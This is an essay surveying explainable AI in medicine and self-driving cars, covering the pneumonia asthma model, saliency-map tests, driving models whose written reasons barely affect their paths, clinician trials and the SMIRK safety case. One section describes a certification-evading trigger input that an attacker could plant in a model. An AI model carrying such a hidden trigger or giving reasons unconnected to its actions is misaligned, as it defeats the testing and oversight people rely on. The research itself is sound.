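A concept-based model has two parts. The first scores the input on concepts that people have chosen, such as "irregular border" for a skin lesion, and the second computes the answer from those scores. A doctor can read and correct the scores. However, MIT News reported in March 2026 that such models sometimes use other learned information, a problem known as leakage. This can happen because a score is a number with many digits, and the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 for "irregular border" may carry information unrelated to borders. The method described in that report takes its concepts from the model's own internal features instead of a list written in advance.

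Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find a network's internal features. They record the activity of the network's neurons on many images, then train the autoencoder, a second network, to rebuild each record from a few features out of a large set. People name a feature by looking at the images on which it is most active, but the name is a guess until someone tests it. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this method to a simple path planner with one camera. They edited pairs of images so that only the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign differed, and certain features responded systematically. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) linked such learned concepts to the outputs of driving models and found that correlations with no causal basis often affected the predictions. It concludes that fully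 understanding how these concepts interact is a largely open problem.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate. Another model, which learned readable rules, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

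The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care because they considered the combination very dangerous. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Using the model to decide whom to send home would have removed the intensive care that kept the death rate low. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20 percent would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5 percent risk for an asthmatic patient. If the hospital then sent the patient home, the risk would rise to 20 percent. A test on held-back records would not reveal the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive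 care.

The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights people can read, over the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct what a network had learned about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

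Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, in which each feature contributes a separate term:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features.

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. A term of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which raises a 10 percent risk to 23 percent. The additive model had 56 terms and was at least as accurate as the alternatives. It assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for logistic regression and 84.9 percent for the better of two less readable methods.

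The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, so the decision not to use it looks right. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the odds of death in 1989 pneumonia data are 20 percent lower with asthma, 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease and over 30 percent lower with a history of chest pain. These estimates vary little between types of model. In more recent intensive-care records, patients with severely raised sodium died less often than patients at the edge of the normal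 range, probably because they received more treatment.

Doctors can repair an additive model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. But deleting the asthma term gives asthma itself no effect on the predicted risk, when the true risk without hospital care is much higher than average. Doctors can't estimate how much higher from the records because so few asthmatic patients went without that care. Other features, such as wheezing, might also carry part of the same pattern. People can read the model's curves, but the curves don't necessarily show causal effects, and it took medical knowledge to recognise the asthma curve as dangerous. The approach also needs features that people can understand. An additive model with one curve for each pixel of a scan would be no easier to understand than a neural network.

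### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't check a heat map of a neural network by reading the network, so they test explanation methods indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the heat maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes can't be describing what the trained network learned. A companion test compares the trained network's maps with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed these tests in 2018. Their maps can look sensible because they trace the edges of objects, which are in the picture regardless of what the network has learned.

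Later work made the result less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to object detectors, the kind of network that finds pedestrians. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomisation to an image classifier designed to be readable, and its maps changed greatly, as they should. Passing these tests is not enough to show that an explanation is useful, because a method that printed the network's weights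 in scrambled order would also pass.

A more direct test is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important. If a map is faithful, hiding its brightest pixels should lower the score much more than hiding the same number at random. But a photograph with grey patches is a form of distribution shift, so the score may drop because of the patches themselves. Filling the gap with realistic background helps, but *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) points out that the fill-in program adds content of its own and may alter the picture outside the gap. The paper repeated its experiment with a very different fill-in program and reached the same main result. Repeating the experiment in this way is a sensible precaution for any deletion test.

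The most convincing way to test an explanation method is to plant a shortcut in the training data, because engineers then know what the explanation should show. For example, they can add a small mark to every diseased scan and train a network on the data. If the network then labels healthy scans as diseased whenever they carry the mark, it is relying on the mark, and a faithful heat map must highlight it. A method that passes can find shortcuts of this kind, but it might still miss a scanner's noise pattern, which is spread over the whole image and leaves no particular place to highlight.

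### The argument for certifying explanations

The asthma case raises the question of whether better tests of a model's predictions could make explanations unnecessary. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a paper from August, prove that for some models they could not. The proof takes a good model f and adds one input v that is zero in every case used for certification:

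f′(x) = f(x) + W × v.

While v is zero, the two models give identical outputs, so their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage are also the same. If v becomes 1 in use, f′ can make serious errors. For example, v could be a sensor channel that reads zero in normal conditions, or a trigger planted by an attacker. The gradient of f′ with respect to v is W even while v is zero, so anyone who can inspect the model's sensitivities can tell f′ from f. A second theorem covers inputs that are nearly constant. In a numerical check, the models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point, while the measured gap between their explanations stayed near 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

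The theorem is correct, and Shakhovska and colleagues call it an existence proof that makes no claim about typical models. It supports access to a model's internals more than it supports explanations in general. The Shapley value of v would be zero in every certification case, because v always has its typical value in those cases. Even the gradient would not reveal a slightly different trap. If the added term were 2W × ReLU(v − 0.5), its gradient would be zero at v = 0, but it would still add W at v = 1. A formal verifier could find both traps if somebody included v = 1 in the set of inputs to check, and so could a single ordinary test with v = 1. The underlying problem, as with the missing wheelchair users, is that people don't test conditions they haven't thought of.

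An inspector also needs to know which sensitivities are wrong. The paper's measure compares a model with a reference profile, which is easy to supply for a model with 46 named features but much harder for one with millions of pixels and weights. Still, it seems right that a regulator who can only send inputs to a supplier's model and read the outputs cannot rule out this kind of failure. The paper suggests auditing models at the supplier or depositing the weights with a third party.

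### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they output a path. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes one way to produce training data for these sentences. A program works out from a driving log what the car did, several vision-language models suggest why, and the suggestion with the most agreement is recorded as the reason. A model trained on this data learns to write plausible explanations of manoeuvres, but what it writes may or may not influence the path it outputs.

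Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the sentence, kept the images the same, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, and also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives their results for three models on the same set of real driving scenes.

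| Model | Path shift when the text is deleted | Path shift when the text gives a different decision | Path shift when the cameras are blanked | Scenes where the path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is any text than on the text's content. Reversing the decision in the text affected a fourth model, ORION, no more than rewording the text did. Of the models, Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to the content, but changing the content has only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

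The last column shows why agreement between words and actions is poor evidence that the words determine the actions. AutoVLA usually goes the way it states, yet changing the statement has little effect, probably because the same images and driving instruction produce both the sentence and the path. The Alpamayo models' paths match their stated direction no more often than chance. This measure is crude, since a small swerve on a bending road could end on the "wrong" side. If that explained the result, the paths of Alpamayo-1.5 should still tend to lie further left when it states "left", but their median endpoints differed by one centimetre.

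One objection to these edits is that they make the text contradict the images, and a good planner should rely on the images over a false sentence. So Manalu and colleagues also removed the object named in the sentence from the images and had the model write a new sentence. The new sentences no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the paths did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

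Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answers questions about causes in a scene and the size of the error in its predicted path. This is weak evidence, because with only 13 models the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. They also gave models contradictory reasons, and the path predicted by Alpamayo-1.5 did not change at all in the one scene they tested. The experiments by Manalu and colleagues, on hundreds of scenes, provide much stronger evidence.

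### The concept display from Motional and MIT

Motional, a robotaxi company, and MIT published a different approach, CW-Net, in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers put a concept classifier, trained on 130 million labelled examples, into the middle of a neural network that plans the car's path. The last part of the planner has to use the resulting concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and a display shows them in real time. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, Tomov (2026) says that the planner acts only on these concepts, so the explanations are causally faithful, and that the design reduces driving performance by less than 1 percent.

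This argument is stronger than any based on a language model's written explanation, because it rests on how the parts are connected. The track tests support it. A car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display had been showing "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The explanation was therefore faithful to a mistaken perception. CW-Net's concepts explain only the steps that come after them, so the researchers could not use them to find out why the network had detected a vehicle.

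In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist. The display showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, and a follow-up analysis found that a separate emergency system had braked. This case is an exception to Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, because the display covers only the planner.

Leakage could also let the concept scores carry information that their names do not describe. The most direct check would be to change one concept's score, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the path changes as expected from the concept's name. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, recommends making such interventions a standard part of evaluation.

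### Bugs, accidents and single decisions

Explanations can be less reliable for finding bugs than for any other use, because engineers can test every suspicion an explanation raises. If a heat map highlights the snow behind a bear, they can try other backgrounds, and if the map was unfaithful, they have lost only some time. They can use Shapley values and internal features the same way. The National Academies compare explanations to the debuggers programmers use, and note that they take a lot of labour. A search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model has no shortcuts, since people can examine only a few of its outputs.

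After an accident, counterfactuals are the most useful method. If the car recorded its sensor data and the company kept the exact software, investigators can replay the crash, remove or move one object at a time, and find out what would have made the car brake. With a logged set of concepts from a system like CW-Net, they could work out whether to look for the fault before or after the concept stage. A logged sentence from a model like Alpamayo-1.5 is at most a lead to check. Investigators would also like to trace the error to the training examples responsible, but the National Academies want more scalable methods for that.

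Explanations are hardest to use for supervising a single decision, because a doctor or safety driver has no time to test them. An additive model is suitable because its terms add up exactly to the prediction. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read. But for one patient with a 93 percent predicted probability of returning, the largest terms were the counts of earlier hospital stays, which a doctor can check against the record. A heat map gives a doctor much less to check, because it may highlight the same lump whether the program classifies it as benign or malignant, and whether or not the program is right.

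## Whether safe use requires an interpretable model

Because post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful, some researchers think that dangerous systems should not contain opaque models at all. A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. The argument for a ban runs as follows:

1. People should use a dangerous system only if they can foresee its failures or catch them in time.
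2. They can do this only if they understand how the system works.
3. Nobody who has to approve or supervise an opaque model understands how it works.
4. So people should not use opaque models in dangerous systems.

### What counts as foreseeing a failure

Few people would dispute that someone has to foresee or catch an AI system's failures. Foreseeing failures can mean knowing which cases will go wrong, or knowing only how often failures occur and under which conditions. Requiring the first kind of knowledge would rule out most medicine, since doctors prescribe drugs knowing the rates of side effects but not which patients will have them.

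Under the looser meaning, safe use does not always require understanding the model. Waymo's record on injury crashes is evidence of safety regardless of how its networks work, and a simple braking controller can catch a bad command from a planner that nobody understands.

How much understanding a model adds to testing it depends on the failure rate the system must meet. Testing alone can be enough for a system that reads medical scans, but not for flight controls. Engineers of conventional flight software also rely on readable requirements and code, which an opaque network lacks. Understanding also helps with untested conditions. The theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues addresses this case, but they propose access to the model's internals, which is less demanding than requiring a model that people can read.

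### Treatments that nobody can explain

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this was false.

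Defenders of opaque models conclude that careful testing is better evidence of safety than an explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses the more interpretable of two programs and it misses more disease, patients can die as a result.

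The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. A pharmacy sells the same molecule that the trial tested, and human bodies change slowly. But the inputs to a program that reads scans change whenever the hospital buys a new scanner, and the supplier may retrain the program every few months. A program can also succeed in a trial by using a shortcut, a kind of failure that drugs don't have. However, a hospital can retest a program on thousands of stored scans in an evening, while nobody can repeat a drug trial every month.

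These differences are mainly a reason for repeated local testing. Defenders of opaque models largely accept this, and would restrict each model to the task it was tested on and keep auditing it in use. Their position is weakest where it takes a long time to learn whether the model was right, or where conditions change faster than evidence accumulates.

Both sides cite the pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death. Defenders of opaque models say that the mistake would have been to use a correct prediction for a different decision, whom to send home, without testing that decision. But a trial of that decision would have sent asthmatic patients home, and some might have died before anyone stopped it. Reading the rule exposed the problem at no risk to anyone. (Asking doctors how treatment had affected the records might have exposed it too.)

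*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley and colleagues, defends interpretability on other grounds by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians find 85 percent of tumours unaided, 95 percent with an opaque system and 92 percent with an interpretable one. If half of them use the opaque system when offered it, they find 90 percent of tumours overall. If nine in ten use the interpretable system when offered that instead, they find 91.3 percent. This is a good reason to build interpretable systems where clinicians won't use opaque ones, but not much of a reason to forbid opaque ones, because clinicians may change their minds when they see the trial results.

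### Rudin's case against the accuracy trade-off

The "lethal prejudice" charge assumes that readable models are less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that they must be. The main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which requires more than 130 pieces of information. A model that fits in one sentence had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

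A program found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the cases to be worth including. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but the program did it in under a minute for the Florida data.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and if these models are numerous and varied, they probably include some that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof. The argument is consistent with the common observation that very different algorithms score about the same on the same data.

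Interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and retraining. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error.

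Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training images. Such a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles a typical sparrow's head. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But the network still learns what counts as similar, so a doctor could see that it had matched a shadow to a typical tumour without knowing whether it had matched the shape, the brightness or the scanner's noise.

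An interpretable model that is about as accurate as an uninterpretable one may still not be good enough. If 6,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, a model with a detection rate one percentage point lower misses 60 more of them. For images, the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy remains an open question that developers have to settle for each task.

Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid an opaque model wherever an equally good interpretable one exists. The other would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of the ban, in which the company must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Hardly any company could prove this, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that there is none. The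 reporting rule seems the best of the three, because companies would have to try interpretable methods and regulators could see how much accuracy would be lost under a ban.

### Explanations or validation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on health care, and colleagues argued that current post-hoc explanations cannot justify individual decisions and that people should rely on validation instead. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a related objection from Babic and colleagues, that the readable function in a post-hoc explanation only approximates the opaque function that makes the decision.

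*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a program can improve a doctor's working understanding of it, make the doctor and program more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. Validation measures a program's average accuracy, which doesn't tell a doctor whether the program is wrong about a particular patient. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help doctors recognize such errors.

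### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Doctors often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

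Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help, in a trial that *JAMA* published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

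*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account by Malcom and Smith, reports that the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up the loss, even when the heat map highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density. To use that clue, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was judging the patient's age from the bones, and then discount its advice. Unsurprisingly, few did so in a handful of cases.

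Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes a later study in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some explanations of the advice highlighted an area of the image, while others gave general reasoning and similar images from earlier patients. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reports that when the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8 percent of the time with a highlighted area and 85.3 percent with general reasoning. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent.

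By these numbers, highlighting an area gives more correct diagnoses overall whenever the program is right more than a quarter of the time. So an explanation can raise average accuracy by making people accept advice more readily, without helping them catch errors. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome.

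| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the output | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row on diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable, because some of the improvement came from the program's advice rather than its explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with a program's predictions and 88.5 percent with heat maps added. The heat maps contributed only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, though Ud Din and colleagues cite this as a positive result. Of the decisions that readers changed because of an explanation, 31 percent got worse. When a hospital used heat maps in its emergency department,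 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

The six safety studies are too few and too small to settle much. One of the two negative results is also weaker than the review suggests. The review reports that 10 clinicians followed the program 86 percent of the time, even on cases chosen because the program was wrong. But *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* gives 86 percent as an average, which apparently includes correct advice. A larger experiment outside the main review, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, found that heat maps, with or without added numerical details, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

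AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with a program's advice, and then with advice and heat maps. The researchers had altered 30 percent of the recommendations by one category. When readers saw altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1 percent of cases without heat maps and 17.8 percent with them. This large drop suggests that heat maps help readers reject wrong advice, but the heat maps always came last, so the readers may simply have become warier of the program.

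A popular safeguard is to have radiologists record their own reading before they see the program's. In the same study, readers who did this still switched from a correct reading to the altered advice in 33.9 percent of cases without heat maps.

The other study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, tested explanations in words. It randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each with or without advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice and by 7.2 points over advice without explanation. But GPT-4's own answers were also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists who simply copied its answers would have gained 5 points. The uncertainty range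 for the 7.2-point gain, 0.3 to 14.2, includes 5, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the explanations and how much from better advice.

Explanations in words might work better than heat maps because they can make claims about the patient that doctors can check. For example, a radiologist can check the scan to judge the claim that "the liver masses suggest that the cancer has spread". Such a claim can be useful even if it does not describe what the model computed. The two positive safety studies in the review used a similar idea. One showed doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. Both studies were small, with only 10 and 16 readers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones.

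Taken together, the larger randomised experiments give no good evidence that heat maps help doctors catch errors. Explanations that doctors can check against the patient are more promising, but nobody has yet shown in a large trial that they work.

### Rule-based and hybrid systems

Some engineers would rather replace learned components with explicit rules, or surround them with such rules. In a symbolic system, people write down the knowledge that the program uses, so they can trace each output back to it. Carchidi recommends "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine such rules with neural networks. Carchidi's examples include Fast Downward, a symbolic planner that solved every problem in a test about stacking blocks, including long ones on which a language model from 2024 mostly failed. Language models have improved greatly since, but the planner keeps the advantage of guaranteeing correct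 answers.

Carchidi concedes that symbolic systems fail outside the knowledge people have given them. The planner in the block-stacking test also receives an exact description of every block, while a car needs a learned perception system to produce such a description of the street.

Companies that sell rule-based tools make bolder claims. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), a trade-magazine article, describes software from Ignite (a venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA) and Oxford Semantic Technologies (owned by Samsung). The software turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and continuously checks the car's behaviour against them. According to the article, this will provide "deterministic evidence" of why the car made every decision. Both companies would benefit if regulators came to expect such evidence.

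The rules can establish whether an action was legal, given what the car detected. They can't show why a neural network chose that action, and, like other checks on a car's actions, they depend on the perception system. A hybrid is therefore most useful for decisions that people can already put into rules, such as keeping a safe distance.

Sellers of opaque models also have a financial interest in this debate. Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from a three-rule model that anyone can copy, and points out that companies can profit from secret models without bearing the consequences of individual mistakes.

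### Which purposes justify a requirement

To debug a model, developers and auditors need access to its internals, but the model doesn't need to be readable as a whole. A survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. Rudin gives the example of a chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, and says that an interpretable model would have exposed this. But the researchers who built the network noticed the problem themselves. The argument therefore justifies giving auditors a right of access, but it doesn't justify banning opaque models.

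The evidence does not support requiring post-hoc explanations for supervising single decisions, although US rules on medical software, covered later, consider whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation. The case for requiring an interpretable model is stronger when the supervisor has relevant information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were visible, a judge could see the omission and adjust for it.

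A review by Blackman and Veerapen (2025) finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction depends on doctors catching the program's errors. They often don't, so a hospital should measure how well its doctors and the program perform together before it relies on the doctors' supervision.

Accident investigators can replay a crash with altered inputs even if nobody understands how the network works, so banning complicated models would do little to help them. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because investigators cannot run a model that its owner refuses to hand over.

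The argument is strongest for accountability, where the person affected has a claim to reasons. Someone refused parole or a loan cannot effectively contest the decision if the stated reason is not the one the model used. A post-hoc explanation of a score like COMPAS might attribute the prediction to the defendant's race, even if the formula used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. Rudin notes that EU data protection law does not make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. These decisions mostly use tables of meaningful facts. Readable models tend to be about as accurate as opaque ones on such data, so requiring them would usually sacrifice little accuracy.

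A person hit by a driverless car has a different complaint, that a company put an unsafe car on the road. The company can answer with its test results, the car's known failure rate and its reasons for releasing it, none of which requires an interpretable pedestrian detector. Doctors are somewhere in between. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that possible liability affects how physicians behave, and that explanations should let them reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. A doctor can often defend a diagnosis using the patient's symptoms and scans, but when the program found something the doctor could not see, the doctor has little to cite except the program's record in trials.

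## Safety cases and technical standards for learned components

Tests, proofs, monitors and explanations each provide part of the evidence about a learned component. In many safety-critical industries, the developer combines this evidence in a safety case to show that the whole system is acceptably safe. Technical standards set out what the case must cover, and a few also call for explanations of how the component works.

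### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians in rain". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that explains why those facts justify the claim.

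Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Suppose a detector found 99 percent of the pedestrians in 10,000 rainy images. This result supports the claim that the detector works in rain only if the images resemble the rain in which the car will drive, the labels are correct, and the images were not in the training data. Writing the argument down turns each of these assumptions into a claim that needs its own evidence.

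AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts this approach to learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern that engineers fill in for their own system. Engineers derive the safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system, so the requirements distinguish errors by the harm they could do. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph.

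Engineers must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To check completeness, they list how conditions vary and look for combinations with no data. In one AMLAS example, a sign reader has to recognise 43 kinds of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Engineers then have to collect one or explain why the gap is harmless. Like a scenario test, this check covers only conditions that somebody has listed.

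### A pedestrian detector from top to bottom

Few companies publish their safety cases. The most complete public example for a learned component is for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK and was released with the code, the data and all 34 documents that the method requires. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects the detection if the object looks too different from the training images. If the monitor accepts the detection, the car brakes at full power.

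The team made the operational design domain as easy as it could, choosing a single-lane country road with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The top claim could be that the car does not hit pedestrians in this domain. To break that claim down, the team held a hazard workshop and identified two hazards. The car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something harmless ("ghost braking"). A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking, so the component needs limits on both kinds of error.

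| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the domain | 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures at various speeds, directions and distances | Coverage checks passed |
| The detector misses at most 7 percent within 50 metres | 92,592 images | 0.18 percent missed |
| The detector gives false detections in at most 0.1 percent of images within 80 metres | 158,066 images | 0.21 percent, which is too many |
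| With the monitor added, the component meets both limits | The same images | 3.2 percent missed, 0.015 percent false |
| The whole system brakes for pedestrians and nothing else | 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a cone, cube or similar shape, each repeated with small random changes | Correct decision every time |

The argument for allowing the detector to miss 7 percent of images is that the camera delivers ten images a second, so the detector gets many chances to see the same person. If misses were independent, it would miss five images in a row only about once in 600,000 sequences. Misses are not independent, so the team also required that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the detector miss the pedestrian at most once.

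### Faults in the published case

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their detailed results give reasons to doubt this. The most serious concerns the monitor, which removed nearly all the false detections but increased the number of missed images within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The average miss rate stays below 7 percent, but the extra misses are very unevenly spread across the three human figures used in the final test. The monitor added 13 misses for the businesswoman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the male construction worker.

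Nearly all the images in which SMIRK missed the worker showed him within 50 metres. Each figure appears in roughly 31,000 images at that range, so the miss rate for the worker was about 8 percent, above the limit set for pedestrians as a whole. SMIRK's requirements also state that it must identify people regardless of appearance. The likely cause of the misses is that the development data contained only three adults in ordinary or business clothes, so the monitor treated a man in work clothes as an unfamiliar object. The claim that the data cover the domain was true of the whole dataset but not of the part used for training.

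The 8 percent figure may understate the effect on the road. SMIRK applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after a single wrong rejection it will not brake for that person, which defeats the argument that the detector gets many chances.
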